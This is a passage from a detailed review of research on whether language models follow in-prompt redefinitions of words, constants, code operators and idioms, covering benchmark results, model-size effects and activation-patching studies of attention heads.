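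Reasoning before answering raised Hermes-4 70B from 2% to 68% on the fixed answers, but the model still sometimes reasoned to the right answer and then wrote the wrong one. These instructions do not redefine any words, but a model that has slipped back into the usual meaning of "doctor" a few times would leave the same kind of pattern in the conversation. Jeripity Venkata's results with false sentences also showed a model being pulled toward its own earlier answer.

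### A familiar phrase and a distant passage

In all these experiments except the longest conversations, the instruction was fairly close to the question. In *MWE-ECL*, He, Villavicencio and colleagues (2026) separated the two by up to about 131,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. They used phrases with a literal and a figurative reading. One item ends with "During the closing shift, Riley spilled the beans," and the model has to choose whether Riley revealed a secret or spilled actual beans. Most people would assume the secret, but one version of the prompt begins with a passage about a warehouse that stores sacks of beans and lentils. Another version begins with a passage about a team guarding plans for a product launch.

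The English test has 25 phrases, each with a literal and a figurative version, and seven amounts of neutral filler text. He and colleagues asked eight models three questions about each item, in separate prompts:

- Which scene does the opening passage describe?
- What does the phrase mean if the opening passage is missing?
- What does the phrase mean if the passage is there?

The answer without the passage shows the model's prior. On the items where the prior is wrong, the passage has to change the model's choice, and the override rate measures how often it does:

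Override rate = items wrong without the passage and right with it / items wrong without the passage

DeepSeek V4 Pro's prior was wrong on 175 items, counting each amount of filler separately. When asked directly, it correctly identified the passage on 173 of them (98.9%), but it chose the right reading on only 141, an override rate of 80.6%. It had identified the passage in 33 of the 34 failures. On these items, a model that always kept its prior would have an override rate of 0%, and one that guessed would have a rate of about 50%.

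Three models, Qwen3.6-Plus, GLM-4.7 and GLM-5.1, had an override rate of 100%. The other four ranged from 87.0% to 93.5%. Reasoning may partly explain the perfect scores, because these three models ran with their providers' default settings, while the researchers turned extended reasoning off for the rest. On a second set of 30 phrases, the two GLM models overrode their priors about 88% of the time, though nobody had checked the answers to that set by hand.

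The passage rarely did any harm. When DeepSeek V4 Pro's prior was already right, adding the passage led to a wrong answer on only 4 of 175 items. Most errors occurred where the passage called for the literal meaning of a common idiom. "Cold feet" led to the most errors, 19 across all the models, and every one was a figurative answer.

### Distance is only part of the problem

If distance alone weakened the passage, the override rate should fall steadily as the filler gets longer. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results do not show this:

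| Filler, in tokens | Identified the passage, all items | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 512 | 100% | 84.6% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 76.9% |
| 8,192 | 98% | 78.3% |
| 32,768 | 100% | 68.0% |
| 65,536 | 100% | 76.0% |
| 131,072 | 96% | 79.2% |

Most of the drop came with the first few hundred words of filler. After that the rate went up and down, which may be chance, since each override rate is based on only about 25 items. Perhaps the rate depends mainly on whether the phrase directly follows the passage. But MiniMax-M3 and Gemma-4-26B had their lowest rates, 80%, with the most filler, so distance may matter more for some models.

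If the question about the passage is in a separate prompt, the model might find the passage in one run and miss it in the other. He and colleagues therefore put both questions in the same prompt, in both orders, for three of the models. DeepSeek V4 Pro identified every passage but chose the right reading only 90% to 92% of the time. These percentages cover all 50 items, including those where the prior was right. If all four or five errors were in the difficult half, the failure rate there would be 16% to 20%, which is close to the rate in the main test. GLM-5.1 made no errors, and MiniMax-M3 scored 92% to 94%.

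The researchers also replaced the neutral filler with misleading cues that favoured the wrong reading. With 16 cues, DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy on the phrases fell to 86.7%, although it could identify the passage almost as well as before. Without the opening passage, the cues lowered accuracy much more, by 38 points, so the passage prevented much of their effect. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 8 points on the phrases, but it also lost 14 points on identifying the passage, so the cues evidently made the passage harder to find as well. Four of the six other models tested with cues barely changed how they read the phrases.

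### Finding a definition and using it

A model that can repeat a definition on request may still fail to apply it. Two studies found the same problem in other tasks. In one, *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven recent models a standing rule, such as always answering in three bullet points, and continued the conversation for up to 12 turns. Whenever a model broke the rule, they asked it in a copy of the conversation what the rule was. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could state the rule. Gemini-3.1-Pro accounted for more than half of the failures, but without it the figure was still 84.4%.

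Some of these failures probably reflect a lack of skill. In longer conversations that Zhu and Yuan ran with six of the models, every number rule the models broke at 50 turns required counting something within the answer, which is difficult even with the rule in plain view. Substituting "forest" for "doctor" requires no counting, so the share for redefinitions could be quite different.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) padded ordinary test questions with irrelevant text. With 30,000 tokens of padding, Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, yet its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy dropped even when the padding was blank space. The models tested are older, and several of the larger ones lost little accuracy on most tasks. Still, added length can make a model worse at using information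 even when no meanings conflict, so a wrong answer after a long document is not by itself evidence that a word's usual meaning overrode the new definition.

The errors in *MWE-ECL* suggest that models fell back on the usual meaning. Mistakes were common where that meaning gave the wrong answer and rare where it gave the right one, whereas a general loss of ability should have increased errors in both cases.

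Du and colleagues also had the model recite the relevant text first, then answer from a short prompt containing only that text and the question. This improved GPT-4o's results on a standard test of long inputs by up to four percent. The same method should work for a glossary, because it moves the definition next to the question.

### Known senses and stipulated meanings

A model has learned two established readings of "spilled the beans" from its training text. The warehouse passage only has to make one of them more likely than the other, and the question lists both as options. Models are good at this kind of choice. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), the best model picked the right dictionary sense from a list 95.6% of the time. Some of the remaining errors may be in the answer key, since experts often disagree about fine distinctions.

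A stipulated meaning depends more on the prompt, which has to supply the whole connection because nothing in pretraining connects "doctor" with "forest". In the pronoun puzzles of Eisenschlos and colleagues, words with unrelated new definitions were also the hardest. An override rate measured on idioms may therefore be too high for glossaries that give words entirely new meanings.

A glossary is easier for the model in one respect, though, because it states the new meaning outright. The warehouse passage never explains what "spilled the beans" means, so the model has to infer it. A fair comparison would place a definition and a scene-setting passage at the same distance from the same question. The closest existing test of distant definitions is still the set of long dialogues by Patel and colleagues, who tested only two models, both from 2023.

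## Redefined constants, code and logic, and the effect of model size

Researchers disagree about whether larger models are better or worse at following a new meaning. A larger model has usually learned a word's ordinary meaning more thoroughly, but it is also better at following instructions, and either effect could be stronger. The dispute began with short questions about redefined symbols and now also covers physical constants, program code and logic.

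### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The question about π redefined as 462 comes from Redefine, a test by Xudong Shen that Wu and Xiao later gave to current models. Redefine was one of 11 winners among 99 entries to the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest run by McKenzie and colleagues that offered money for tasks on which larger models do worse. Random guessing scores 50% on the test. People who checked a sample of its questions agreed with the answer key every time.

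The organisers ranked models by how much computation went into training them. The trends on Redefine were noisy, but in every series of models the largest scored lower than the smallest. The smallest models all scored above 50%, while more than half of the largest scored 50% or less, including Chinchilla and PaLM, the two trained with the most computation. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt.

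The smallest models scored above chance, which is odd because models of that size are poor at answering questions of any kind. In the π example, the digit 4 occurs in the prompt and the digit 3 does not, so a model that just tends to repeat recent text would answer correctly. If that explains the high scores, part of the decline comes from larger models losing this tendency, not from getting worse at using definitions. McKenzie and colleagues did not test this explanation.

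Some of the contest's trends reversed in still larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports results on all 11 winning tasks for PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. On six tasks, scores fell at first but rose again in the largest model. On four they kept falling, and on one they improved with size. With one solved example added to the prompt, the four falling trends turned upward or leveled off.

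The proposed explanation is that each task contains an easier one that leads to the wrong answer. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the easier task, and the largest may manage the real one. For a redefined symbol, the easier task would be to answer by the usual meaning. This doesn't fully fit Redefine, where the smallest models did better than guessing and the largest PaLM did not. But accuracy evidently did not keep falling, since GPT-6-astra got almost all of the same questions right. That model differs from PaLM in much more than size, so its score is weak evidence of what size alone does.

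### Swapped function names in Python

*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* applied the same idea to program code. In Python, "len" gives the length of something and "print" displays a value. After a line of code swaps the two names, a programmer has to write "len(print(x))" to display the length of x.

The researchers collected 1,000 functions from 559 public code repositories. Each function had a short description and used at least two of Python's built-in functions. The researchers added a line at the top to swap two of these built-ins, then compared the probabilities of two continuations: the original code, which was now wrong, and a corrected version with the two names exchanged.

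Every model the researchers scored this way preferred the wrong version every time, so they looked for a trend in how strongly the models preferred it. In the GPT-3 and OPT families, larger models preferred the wrong version more strongly. In CodeGen, a family trained on program code, size made little difference. OpenAI's Codex improved with size, but the study included only two versions.

The researchers could not get probabilities from chat models, so they showed each model both versions and asked which was correct. Two Claude models from 2023 chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less than 4% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%.

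These results clearly show that the models of the time fell back on the usual meanings. They are weaker evidence about the effect of model size, because the wrong version of each function was real code from a popular repository. A model may have processed that exact text in training, and larger models tend to memorise more.

The score also measures only how much a model prefers normal code after the swap, not how much the swap changed its preference. In an invented example, a small model prefers normal code by 4 nats without the swap line and by 3 nats with it, while a large model goes from 10 nats to 6. The swap reduced the large model's preference by 4 nats and the small model's by only 1, but the large model gets the worse score because its preference for normal Python was stronger to begin with. Wang's comparison with neutral words avoids this problem.

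### New values for constants and units

Stringli and colleagues made the most detailed study of redefined constants. They tested 19 models released up to early 2025, among them three sizes of Llama 3.1, three Mistral models and six versions of Claude. They gave each of 15 constants, from π and the speed of light to zero, five new meanings:

| Kind of new meaning | Example for π |
|---|---|
| A nearby value | 4.5 |
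| A distant value | 500 |
| An absurd value | −10 |
| Another constant of similar size | the golden ratio, about 1.6 |
| Another constant of very different size | Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ |

The researchers call the last two "swaps", but the prompt changes only one of the two constants. It redefines π as Planck's constant without giving a number. The model therefore has to recall the value of Planck's constant while ignoring what it learned about π, which may be one reason these redefinitions were the hardest.

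The questions had three levels of difficulty. For π, the easiest task was to give its first digit, the next was to multiply it by 3, and the hardest was to calculate the surface area of the Earth. Models wrote an answer or chose from four options. The researchers also redefined 16 units of measure, for example by giving a minute 100 seconds.

They focused on anchored responses, which are answers that were right before the redefinition and that a model repeats afterwards, when they are no longer right. With absurd values, the 19 models anchored on 0% to 33% of the first-digit questions when they wrote their own answers. With the hardest swaps and the hardest questions, the range was 7% to 73%.

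The multiple-choice format made anchoring more common in some models, presumably because the old answer was among the options. On the hardest swaps and questions, Llama 70B's anchoring rate rose from 33% to 73%.

Adding solved examples with redefined values was the most effective change to the prompt. On that hardest combination, it gave the lowest rate of anchoring for half the models. Asking a model to reason step by step did not help, and extended thinking made little difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best and worst kinds of prompt differed by 16 percentage points on average, which is only two or three constants out of 15.

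### Does anchoring increase with size?

Stringli and colleagues conclude that larger models anchor more. Their clearest example is the Llama family on the hardest swaps and questions, with answers in the model's own words:

| Llama 3.1 model | Solved the original question | Anchored after redefinition | Anchored as a share of solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 8 of 15 (53%) | 3 of 15 (20%) | 38% |
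| 70 billion | 12 of 15 (80%) | 5 of 15 (33%) | 42% |
| 405 billion | 11 of 15 (73%) | 8 of 15 (53%) | 73% |

The last column, which is not in the paper, divides by the original success rate because a model is unlikely to revert to an old answer that it could never work out. This almost removes the difference between the two smaller models, but the largest still differs noticeably from both.

The division is only approximate, because a model may have anchored on constants whose original questions it had not solved. Mistral Large gave the old answer for 11 constants but had solved only eight of the original questions, so its share would be 138%. This is possible because the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each new answer with the old correct one, whether or not the tested model had found the old one earlier. Across the two smaller Mistral models, the share fell from 80% to 70% as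 size increased.

The numbers are also very small. Each constant is worth 6.67 percentage points, and the whole increase from the smallest Llama to the largest comes from five answers. If both models really anchored equally often, a gap at least this wide would still occur about 13% of the time by Fisher's exact test. (The test assumes that the answers are independent, which is not quite true here because both models answered the same questions.)

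Refusals account for some of the gap. The smallest Llama declined to answer four of the 15 questions, and the other two declined one each. Leaving out refusals changes the three rates to 27%, 36% and 57%.

The increase was much larger in multiple choice, where the three models anchored on 3, 11 and 14 of the 15 constants. That difference is too large to be due to chance. But the smallest model's rate, 20%, is about what random guessing among four options would produce, so it may show only that the model couldn't do the physics.

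The other kinds of question do not show the same trend. These are the percentages of anchored responses for the Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, again in their own words:

| Question | Absurd value | Constant of very different size |
|---|---|---|
| First digit | 0 / 7 / 0 | 20 / 33 / 27 |
| Simple calculation | 0 / 0 / 0 | 27 / 13 / 7 |
| Several steps | 13 / 13 / 27 | 20 / 33 / 53 |

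Multi-step questions were the only kind on which the largest model clearly anchored most often. On simple calculations with a swapped constant, anchoring became less common as models got larger.

The questions with several steps are harder, and 11 of the 15 do not mention the redefined constant, which affects what counts as a right answer. One asks for the diagonal of a square with sides of 5 units, and another asks for the gravitational force between two masses. Only two of the simple calculations leave the constant out.

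When a question doesn't mention the constant, the old answer is arguably still correct. Redefining "π", for example, does not change the Earth's surface area. If the symbol now stands for Planck's constant, the formula for the surface area of a sphere is no longer 4πr². Putting the new value into the old formula would give the Earth an area of about a tenth of a square nanometre, and setting π to −10 would give a negative area. A model that answers 510 million square kilometres may have ignored the redefinition, or it may have correctly recognised that the redefinition doesn't affect the question. The data don't show which it did, and a larger model might be more likely to do either.

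Some of these questions have less of this problem than others. Redefining the speed of light as 10 metres per second sounds more like a request to imagine different physics, and a reader could reasonably expect the energy in 8 grams of matter to change too.

Model size had no consistent effect on anchoring in questions about units, which usually name the redefined unit. With absurd values, the hardest questions and free-form answers, the three Llama models anchored on 25%, 13% and 25% of the units, and the three Mistral models on 31%, 31% and 13%. These results do not support Stringli and colleagues' claim that larger models consistently anchored more on units too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had solved 94% of the hardest original questions about units, gave no anchored responses with distant or absurd values.

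### Operators with exchanged meanings

Larger tests of program code include reasoning models. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote complete rules for a small C-like programming language. In one version of the rules, common operators swap meanings, so "+" subtracts, "−" adds and "<" means "greater than". In another, unfamiliar letters from the Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords. The model receives the rules and a program and must work out the final value of every variable.

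The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 162 short programs with a median length of 19 lines. The rules were written in K, a notation for describing programming languages. All the models reasoned before answering, though Llama-3.3 did so because it was prompted to.

| Model | Usual meanings | Exchanged meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 75 | 3 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | 81 | 2 | 40 |
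| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 93 | 21 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | 88 | 2 | 58 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 |

Exchanging operators hurt performance more than replacing them with unfamiliar letters in every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is strong evidence of interference, because the rules in both versions have the same structure and differ only in their symbols. The unfamiliar letters did less harm even though they had the disadvantage of making the programs much longer in tokens.

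In a separate multiple-choice test, most of the models matched rules to their descriptions almost perfectly, including the rules with swapped meanings, so the failures did not come from misreading the rules. The models could recognise the new rule for "+" and still add when they ran the program.

Step-by-step reasoning alone did not solve this. It raised Llama-3.3's score from 29% to 75% when the operators had their usual meanings, but when the meanings were exchanged, the score went from 4% to 3%. The model became much better at running programs, but it apparently still used the operators' usual meanings.

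Model size explains little of the pattern. DeepSeek-Llama, with 70 billion weights, did no better with exchanged operators than DeepSeek-Qwen, with 14 billion. Qwen2.5 and QwQ both have 32 billion weights and come from the same developer, but with step-by-step prompting Qwen2.5 scored 8% and QwQ scored 71%. But QwQ's score dropped to 7% when the researchers wrote the rules in a second notation, which divides each calculation into smaller steps. Gemini scored 98% with that notation.

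Longer programs were hard even for Gemini. The longest were computer-generated, with a median of 794 lines, and took about 190 steps to run. Gemini solved 69% of them with the usual meanings and 26% or 39% with exchanged ones, depending on the notation. If errors were independent, one extra error every 200 to 330 steps would be enough to cause this drop. So a tendency to revert to the usual meaning can be too weak to notice in short programs and still make the model fail on most long ones.

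*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) used the same language for an easier task. The model only has to say whether a program runs or stops with an error and, if it stops, which rule it breaks. On the short programs, new symbols now caused larger losses than exchanged ones, with a median of 32 points against 19.

This does not contradict the earlier study, because exchanging the operators hardly matters for most of these errors. A sixth of the programs are valid, and the rest contain one of five errors, such as an undeclared variable or a "break" outside a loop. Of these errors, only division by zero involves an operator whose meaning changes. A model that missed every division by zero but made no other mistakes would lose 17 points, and the three best models lost 18 to 27. The new symbols also replace keywords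 such as "break".

The study tested four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, so it bears on the dispute about model size. With step-by-step prompting and the operators' meanings swapped, the models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights scored 25%, 49%, 74% and 81%. Each score was between 71% and 82% of what the same model scored with the usual meanings, and there was no sign that the larger models kept to those meanings more.

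### Why studies of size disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how studies count. The rate of anchored responses is roughly the product of two others:

Anchored responses = share of original questions the model can solve × share of those on which it ignores the redefinition

In an invented example, a small model can solve 30% of the original questions and ignores the redefinition on 80% of those, so it anchors on 24% of all questions. A large model can solve 90% and ignores the redefinition on 40% of those, so it anchors on 36%. The large model follows definitions better but produces more anchored responses.

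These two factors help reconcile Stringli and colleagues' results with those on flipped labels, where larger models reversed their answers more readily. Even a fairly small model can often tell a good review from a bad one, so the strength of the prior changes less with size, and the flipped-label results mostly reflect the ability to override it. In physics problems, the strength of the prior changes a great deal with size. In Wang's regression, larger models also showed less interference than smaller models with equally strong priors.

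Better performance on the original questions does not fully explain why larger models anchor more. The largest Llama solved no more of the hardest original questions than the middle one but still anchored more, though on only three more constants. Across 1,000 functions, larger GPT-3 and OPT models were more confident in the wrong Python code. Size alone can therefore make the usual meaning harder to displace in language models with little training after pretraining. Newer models trained to reason show little sign of this effect, and differences in their training matter more than their number of weights.

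### Redefined logic operators

The strongest models still make such errors occasionally. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on 30 short problems on logic and digital circuits. On problems that redefine an operator or a component, Claude and ChatGPT each scored 85.7% and Gemini scored 71.4%. These percentages fit a set of seven problems, with one error each for Claude and ChatGPT and two for Gemini.

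One of the problems changes the meaning of two letters written side by side. In Boolean algebra, "AB" normally means "A and B", "+" means "or", and "A′" means "not A". The problem defines AB as A + B and asks for a simpler form of AB + A′B. The answer would usually be B, but under the new definition the expression becomes (A + B) + (A′ + B), which is always true because either A or A′ must be true. Claude used the new meaning, while ChatGPT and Gemini answered B.

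The models' answer may be defensible, because the paper gives the rule both as a definition and as the bare equation "AB = A + B". If the models received the equation, they could have read it as a fact about A and B instead of a new meaning for "AB". "And" and "or" give the same result only when A and B are equal, and the expression then does simplify to B.

The second case concerns the NAND gate, a circuit component that outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. The problem describes one that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is how an AND gate works. Claude rejected this description and used the standard one. Thota and colleagues count this as an error, but the description looks more like a false statement about NAND gates than a new definition.

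The paper's statistics are unreliable. The scores for the five kinds of problem imply two errors each for Claude and ChatGPT, but their overall accuracy of 90% implies three. The percentages of errors by cause should total 100% for each model, but they total 33% for Claude and 67% for ChatGPT. The supposedly complete list of failures includes eight wrong answers from Gemini, but Gemini's overall score of 80% implies six.

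Thota and colleagues name falling back on the usual meaning as the most common error, but they attribute three wrong answers to it and seven to assuming something the problem did not specify, such as whether a reset signal is active when high or low. Redefinitions were also not clearly the hardest kind of problem. They tied for the lowest score with Claude and Gemini, and ChatGPT did slightly worse on problems about ambiguous hardware. The study is good evidence that strong models can fall back on a usual meaning in an elementary problem, but not of how often they do.

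### Misleading names in reasoning models

Three other studies found that reasoning doesn't always prevent familiar meanings from misleading a model. De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, replaced digits and arithmetic operators with new symbols, some of which were real words with misleading associations. In tests of four models, two of them reasoning models, these associations significantly lowered accuracy on simple sums.

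Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, changed a causal claim instead of a word's meaning. In one example, they told a model that heavy rain makes deserts expand and asked whether heavy rain promotes the growth of cactuses. To answer as intended, the model has to treat the false claim as true and combine it with what it learned about deserts in training. GPT-4o and the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored close to 50% on yes-or-no questions like this, no better than guessing. Both models scored at least 90% when the added claim agreed with what they had learned in training.

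The hardest physics questions require something similar, because a model has to drop one remembered value and keep the rest of its physics. But the claim about rain is a false statement rather than a definition, so these scores are probably worse than they would be for a clearly stated new meaning.

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested QwQ-32B on a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, in which other words replaced the usual names for the actions and conditions. Accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the words. The model did worst when the words suggested actions that undo each other, such as "open" and "close", or together described a different activity, such as gardening or a court case. It did better with unrelated words. When the names were random strings, the model recognised the original puzzle, translated the strings back into the familiar actions and finished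 in about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for the other names.

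## What happens inside the network

Test scores show how often a model uses a word's usual meaning instead of the new one, but not how the network arrives at its answer. To find out, researchers record the values a model calculates while producing an answer, change some of them and see whether the answer changes. This requires access to the model's weights, so most of the evidence comes from small open models.

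### Layers, attention heads and the residual stream

For each token in the prompt, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The list has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 model and 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B. It starts out as a fixed entry for the token, and every layer adds to it twice. First, several attention heads each give a weight to every token up to the current one and bring in information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Then a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately, adds more information, including facts the model has learned about the word:

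State after a layer = state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model turns the state of the final token into logits for the next one.

In the glossary example, attention heads have to carry information about "forest" from the glossary line to the second "doctor", or directly to the end of the prompt.

### Activation patching

The values a network calculates while processing a prompt are called activations. Activation patching copies some of them from one run of a model into another. Wang used it to look for activations that could restore the lead a target loses when the prompt redefines a familiar word. The model first processes the neutral prompt, which defines a bland word instead, and the program saves the activations. The model then processes the conflict prompt, but the program replaces the activations at certain tokens in one layer with the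 saved ones and lets the rest of the calculation proceed as normal.

The result is a recovery score:

R = (patched − conflict) / (neutral − conflict)

Each term is the target's logit minus the distractor's at the end of the prompt. Suppose this difference is 6 in the neutral prompt, 2 in the conflict prompt and 5 after patching (invented figures). R is then (5 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 0.75. A score of 1 means the patch restored the difference to its neutral-prompt value, and 0 means it had no effect. A negative score means the patch reduced the difference further.

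### Three positions restore the lead

Wang patched five models with 1 to 2 billion weights, using only items that redefine a word as its antonym and present this as the rule of a game. In one item, "small" means "big" and the distractor is "tiny". For each model, Wang kept only items where the familiar word, target and distractor were each a single token and the model showed interference, since otherwise there would be no lost lead to restore. This left 32 items for four of the models and 14 for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B.

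The patches covered up to three positions: the defined word ("small"), the target in the definition ("big") and the defined word again in the question. The neutral prompt has other words in place of "small". "Big" is the same token in both prompts, but its activations differ because different words come before it.

| Model | Layer | R, all three positions | R, defined word and question word | R, all three, target from another item |
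|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, pretrained | 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | −4.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tuned | 15 | 0.92 | 0.59 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B, pretrained | 12 | 1.05 | 0.69 | −0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B, tuned | 3 | 1.04 | 0.68 | −2.43 |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 1.06 | 0.87 | −1.14 |

Patching all three positions restored nearly the whole lead in every model. Patching only one restored at most about a third of it and often made it much worse, probably because the model then has a definition for one word and a question about another. For example, patching just the defined word in the tuned Gemma model gave an R of −3.33.

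High scores are less surprising at early layers. Before the first layer, patching the defined word and the question word turns the conflict prompt into the neutral one, so R has to be 1. Three of the five results come from layer 2 or 3, where the model has done little processing. The results from layers 12 and 15 are more informative, because they suggest that even halfway through the network, most of the information that decides between the two answers is still at these three positions.

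The comparison with two positions is also biased toward the three-position patch, because Wang used the layer where that patch worked best. To check this, Wang repeatedly chose the settings on some items and tested them on the others. The three-position patch did better in 83% to 100% of these splits, depending on the model, but in the two tuned models the 95% interval for its advantage included zero.

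### Lowering the distractor is not enough

In the last column of the table, the activations at the defined word and the question word still come from the right neutral prompt, but those at the target come from another item. This lowered recovery in all 142 combinations of item and model, and average recovery was negative in every model.

The separate logits show what went wrong. These are the average changes in the pretrained Gemma-2-2B, in nats:

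| Patch | Target logit | Distractor logit | Target's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three positions from the same item | +0.17 | −3.72 | +3.89 |
| Target from another item | −8.04 | −6.02 | −2.03 |
| All three positions from another item | −7.95 | −5.81 | −2.14 |

The distractor's logit fell further in the two patches that failed than in the one that worked. Those patches failed because the target's logit fell further still. A method for suppressing a word's usual meaning could therefore lower the unwanted answer and still make the model less likely to choose the right one. (A lower logit does not by itself make a word less probable, because every other logit may have fallen too, but the lead still gives the odds between the two.)

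Wang acknowledges a weakness in the swap, which is that the other item usually has a different target. If its target is "cold", the patch more or less changes the definition to "small means cold", so "big" unsurprisingly loses support. The experiment shows that the answer depends on the activations at the target's position, but not whether those activations also contain a link to the defined word. Testing that would require a donor prompt with the same target but a different defined word.

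Antonyms are also the only kind of redefinition where a stronger prior did not clearly predict more interference. The patching results therefore can't explain why strong associations make words like "doctor" harder to redefine.

### Heads that favour a stored fact or the prompt

Older studies looked for individual attention heads that determine whether a model repeats a remembered fact or a false statement in the prompt. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used prompts that make a false claim, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then ask for the capital. They converted each head's output directly into logits to see whether it raised "Warsaw" or "London" more. Heads that raise the remembered answer more are called memory heads, and those that raise the prompt's answer more are called in-context heads.

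When the researchers multiplied the output of one memory head in Pythia-1.4B by −0.7, which reverses the head's contribution, the share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 26% to 86.2%. The share of remembered capitals fell from 43% to 4%. Before this change, the model had given the remembered capital more often for countries that were common in its training text, much as stronger associations caused more interference in Wang's experiment. Afterwards, a country's frequency no longer affected how often the model gave the remembered capital.

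The head mainly raised the logits of geographical words. Reversing it did not work on a wider range of facts, where both remembered and prompted answers became less common. The reversal probably removes a source of geographical knowledge rather than making the model rely more on the prompt in general.

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) found both kinds of heads in the later layers. They blocked attention from the final token to different parts of the prompt, one group of layers at a time. The final token first received information about the question and later picked up an answer, either from the country's name or from the false statement. In this account, the two answers compete only late in the network.

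In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used prompts that sound more like redefinitions, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The smallest GPT-2 completed 96% of them with the false answer. The two heads that did most to favour the stored fact put most of their attention on "Google" and lowered its logit, rather than raising the logit of "Apple". The usual answer can therefore become more likely because the network suppresses the new one, which is another reason to measure the two logits separately.

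Models also favored the stored fact more often when the two answers were similar in meaning. Pythia-6.9B favored it in 30% of all prompts, but in almost 45% of those with the most similar answers.

### Heads in newer models

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the iPhone experiment and confirmed its main findings for GPT-2 and Pythia. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B, where the choice between the prompt's answer and the stored fact was much less concentrated in a few heads. Only one head clearly promoted the prompt's answer. Switching it off, or boosting the two heads that most promoted the stored fact, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Either this model spreads the choice over many heads, or reading logits from individual heads misses the important ones.

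Their other tests cast doubt on whether GPT-2 treated these prompts as redefinitions. When the researchers replaced "Redefine" with five other openings, including "Verify" and "Fact Check", GPT-2 still gave the stored fact in only 2% to 6% of cases. But when they turned the second sentence into a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", that share rose from 5% to 50%. In many of the cases where GPT-2 seemed to use the new information, it was probably just repeating the previous sentence.

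The result also depended on which facts were tested. Many prompts asked about products whose names contain the answer, such as the Honda Aviator. Boosting the two GPT-2 heads made the model output the stored fact instead of the one in the prompt mainly in the categories full of such names.

Other work suggests that attention heads do not have fixed roles. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) tested both false statements made by swapping one name and coherent passages that support a false answer. Of the four heads that most affected use of the prompt with the swapped names, two had the opposite effect with the coherent passages. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports in its review of this research that the combined effect of several interventions is not always the sum of their separate effects.

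Attention heads may not be the only cause. Jeripity Venkata cites experiments from 2025 that traced errors both to copying heads that fail to retain information from the prompt and to feed-forward blocks that overwrite it with stored knowledge. If the feed-forward blocks are an important cause, adjusting heads alone will not be enough.

All these studies concern facts, not the meanings of words, so nobody knows whether the same heads would matter when "doctor" means "forest".

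### A misleading word in program code

*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) reports activation patching experiments on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The researchers wrote 45 short Python functions whose names and comments matched the code, then changed a word or a piece of code to create a mismatch. In one example, the code checks whether a number is even, but the surrounding wording contains "odd". The models had to predict the function's output.

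Accuracy was 73% to 89% when everything matched and averaged 39.7 points lower when it did not. Many wrong answers were what the misleading word suggested. The drop was this large partly because the researchers used only functions that caused a conflict in at least one of the models.

They then patched each token in each layer, using a recovery score like Wang's:

| Patched token | Layer with the most recovery | Median recovery |
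|---|---|---|
| The changed word or code | about 2 | 1.01 |
| A few tokens in between | 10 to 11 | 0.52 |
| The last token before the answer | 23 to 26 | 1.00 |

The first and last rows are nearly inevitable, because patching the only part that differs early in the network amounts to switching prompts, and patching the final token late in the network amounts to copying the other answer. The middle row is more informative. In a typical comparison, only one token between the differing part and the final token had a substantial effect. In the example above, it was the "0" in the code's test for even numbers. The misleading word had apparently changed how the model represented the code itself, well before the final layers.

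This differs from Jin and colleagues' account, in which two answers compete near the end of the network. Either process could cause trouble when a prompt redefines a word. If "doctor" changes how the model represents the words around it, correcting the last few layers may come too late. However, "odd" keeps its usual meaning in these prompts and misdescribes the code, so the study is only indirect evidence about redefinition.

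### Connecting a word with its definition

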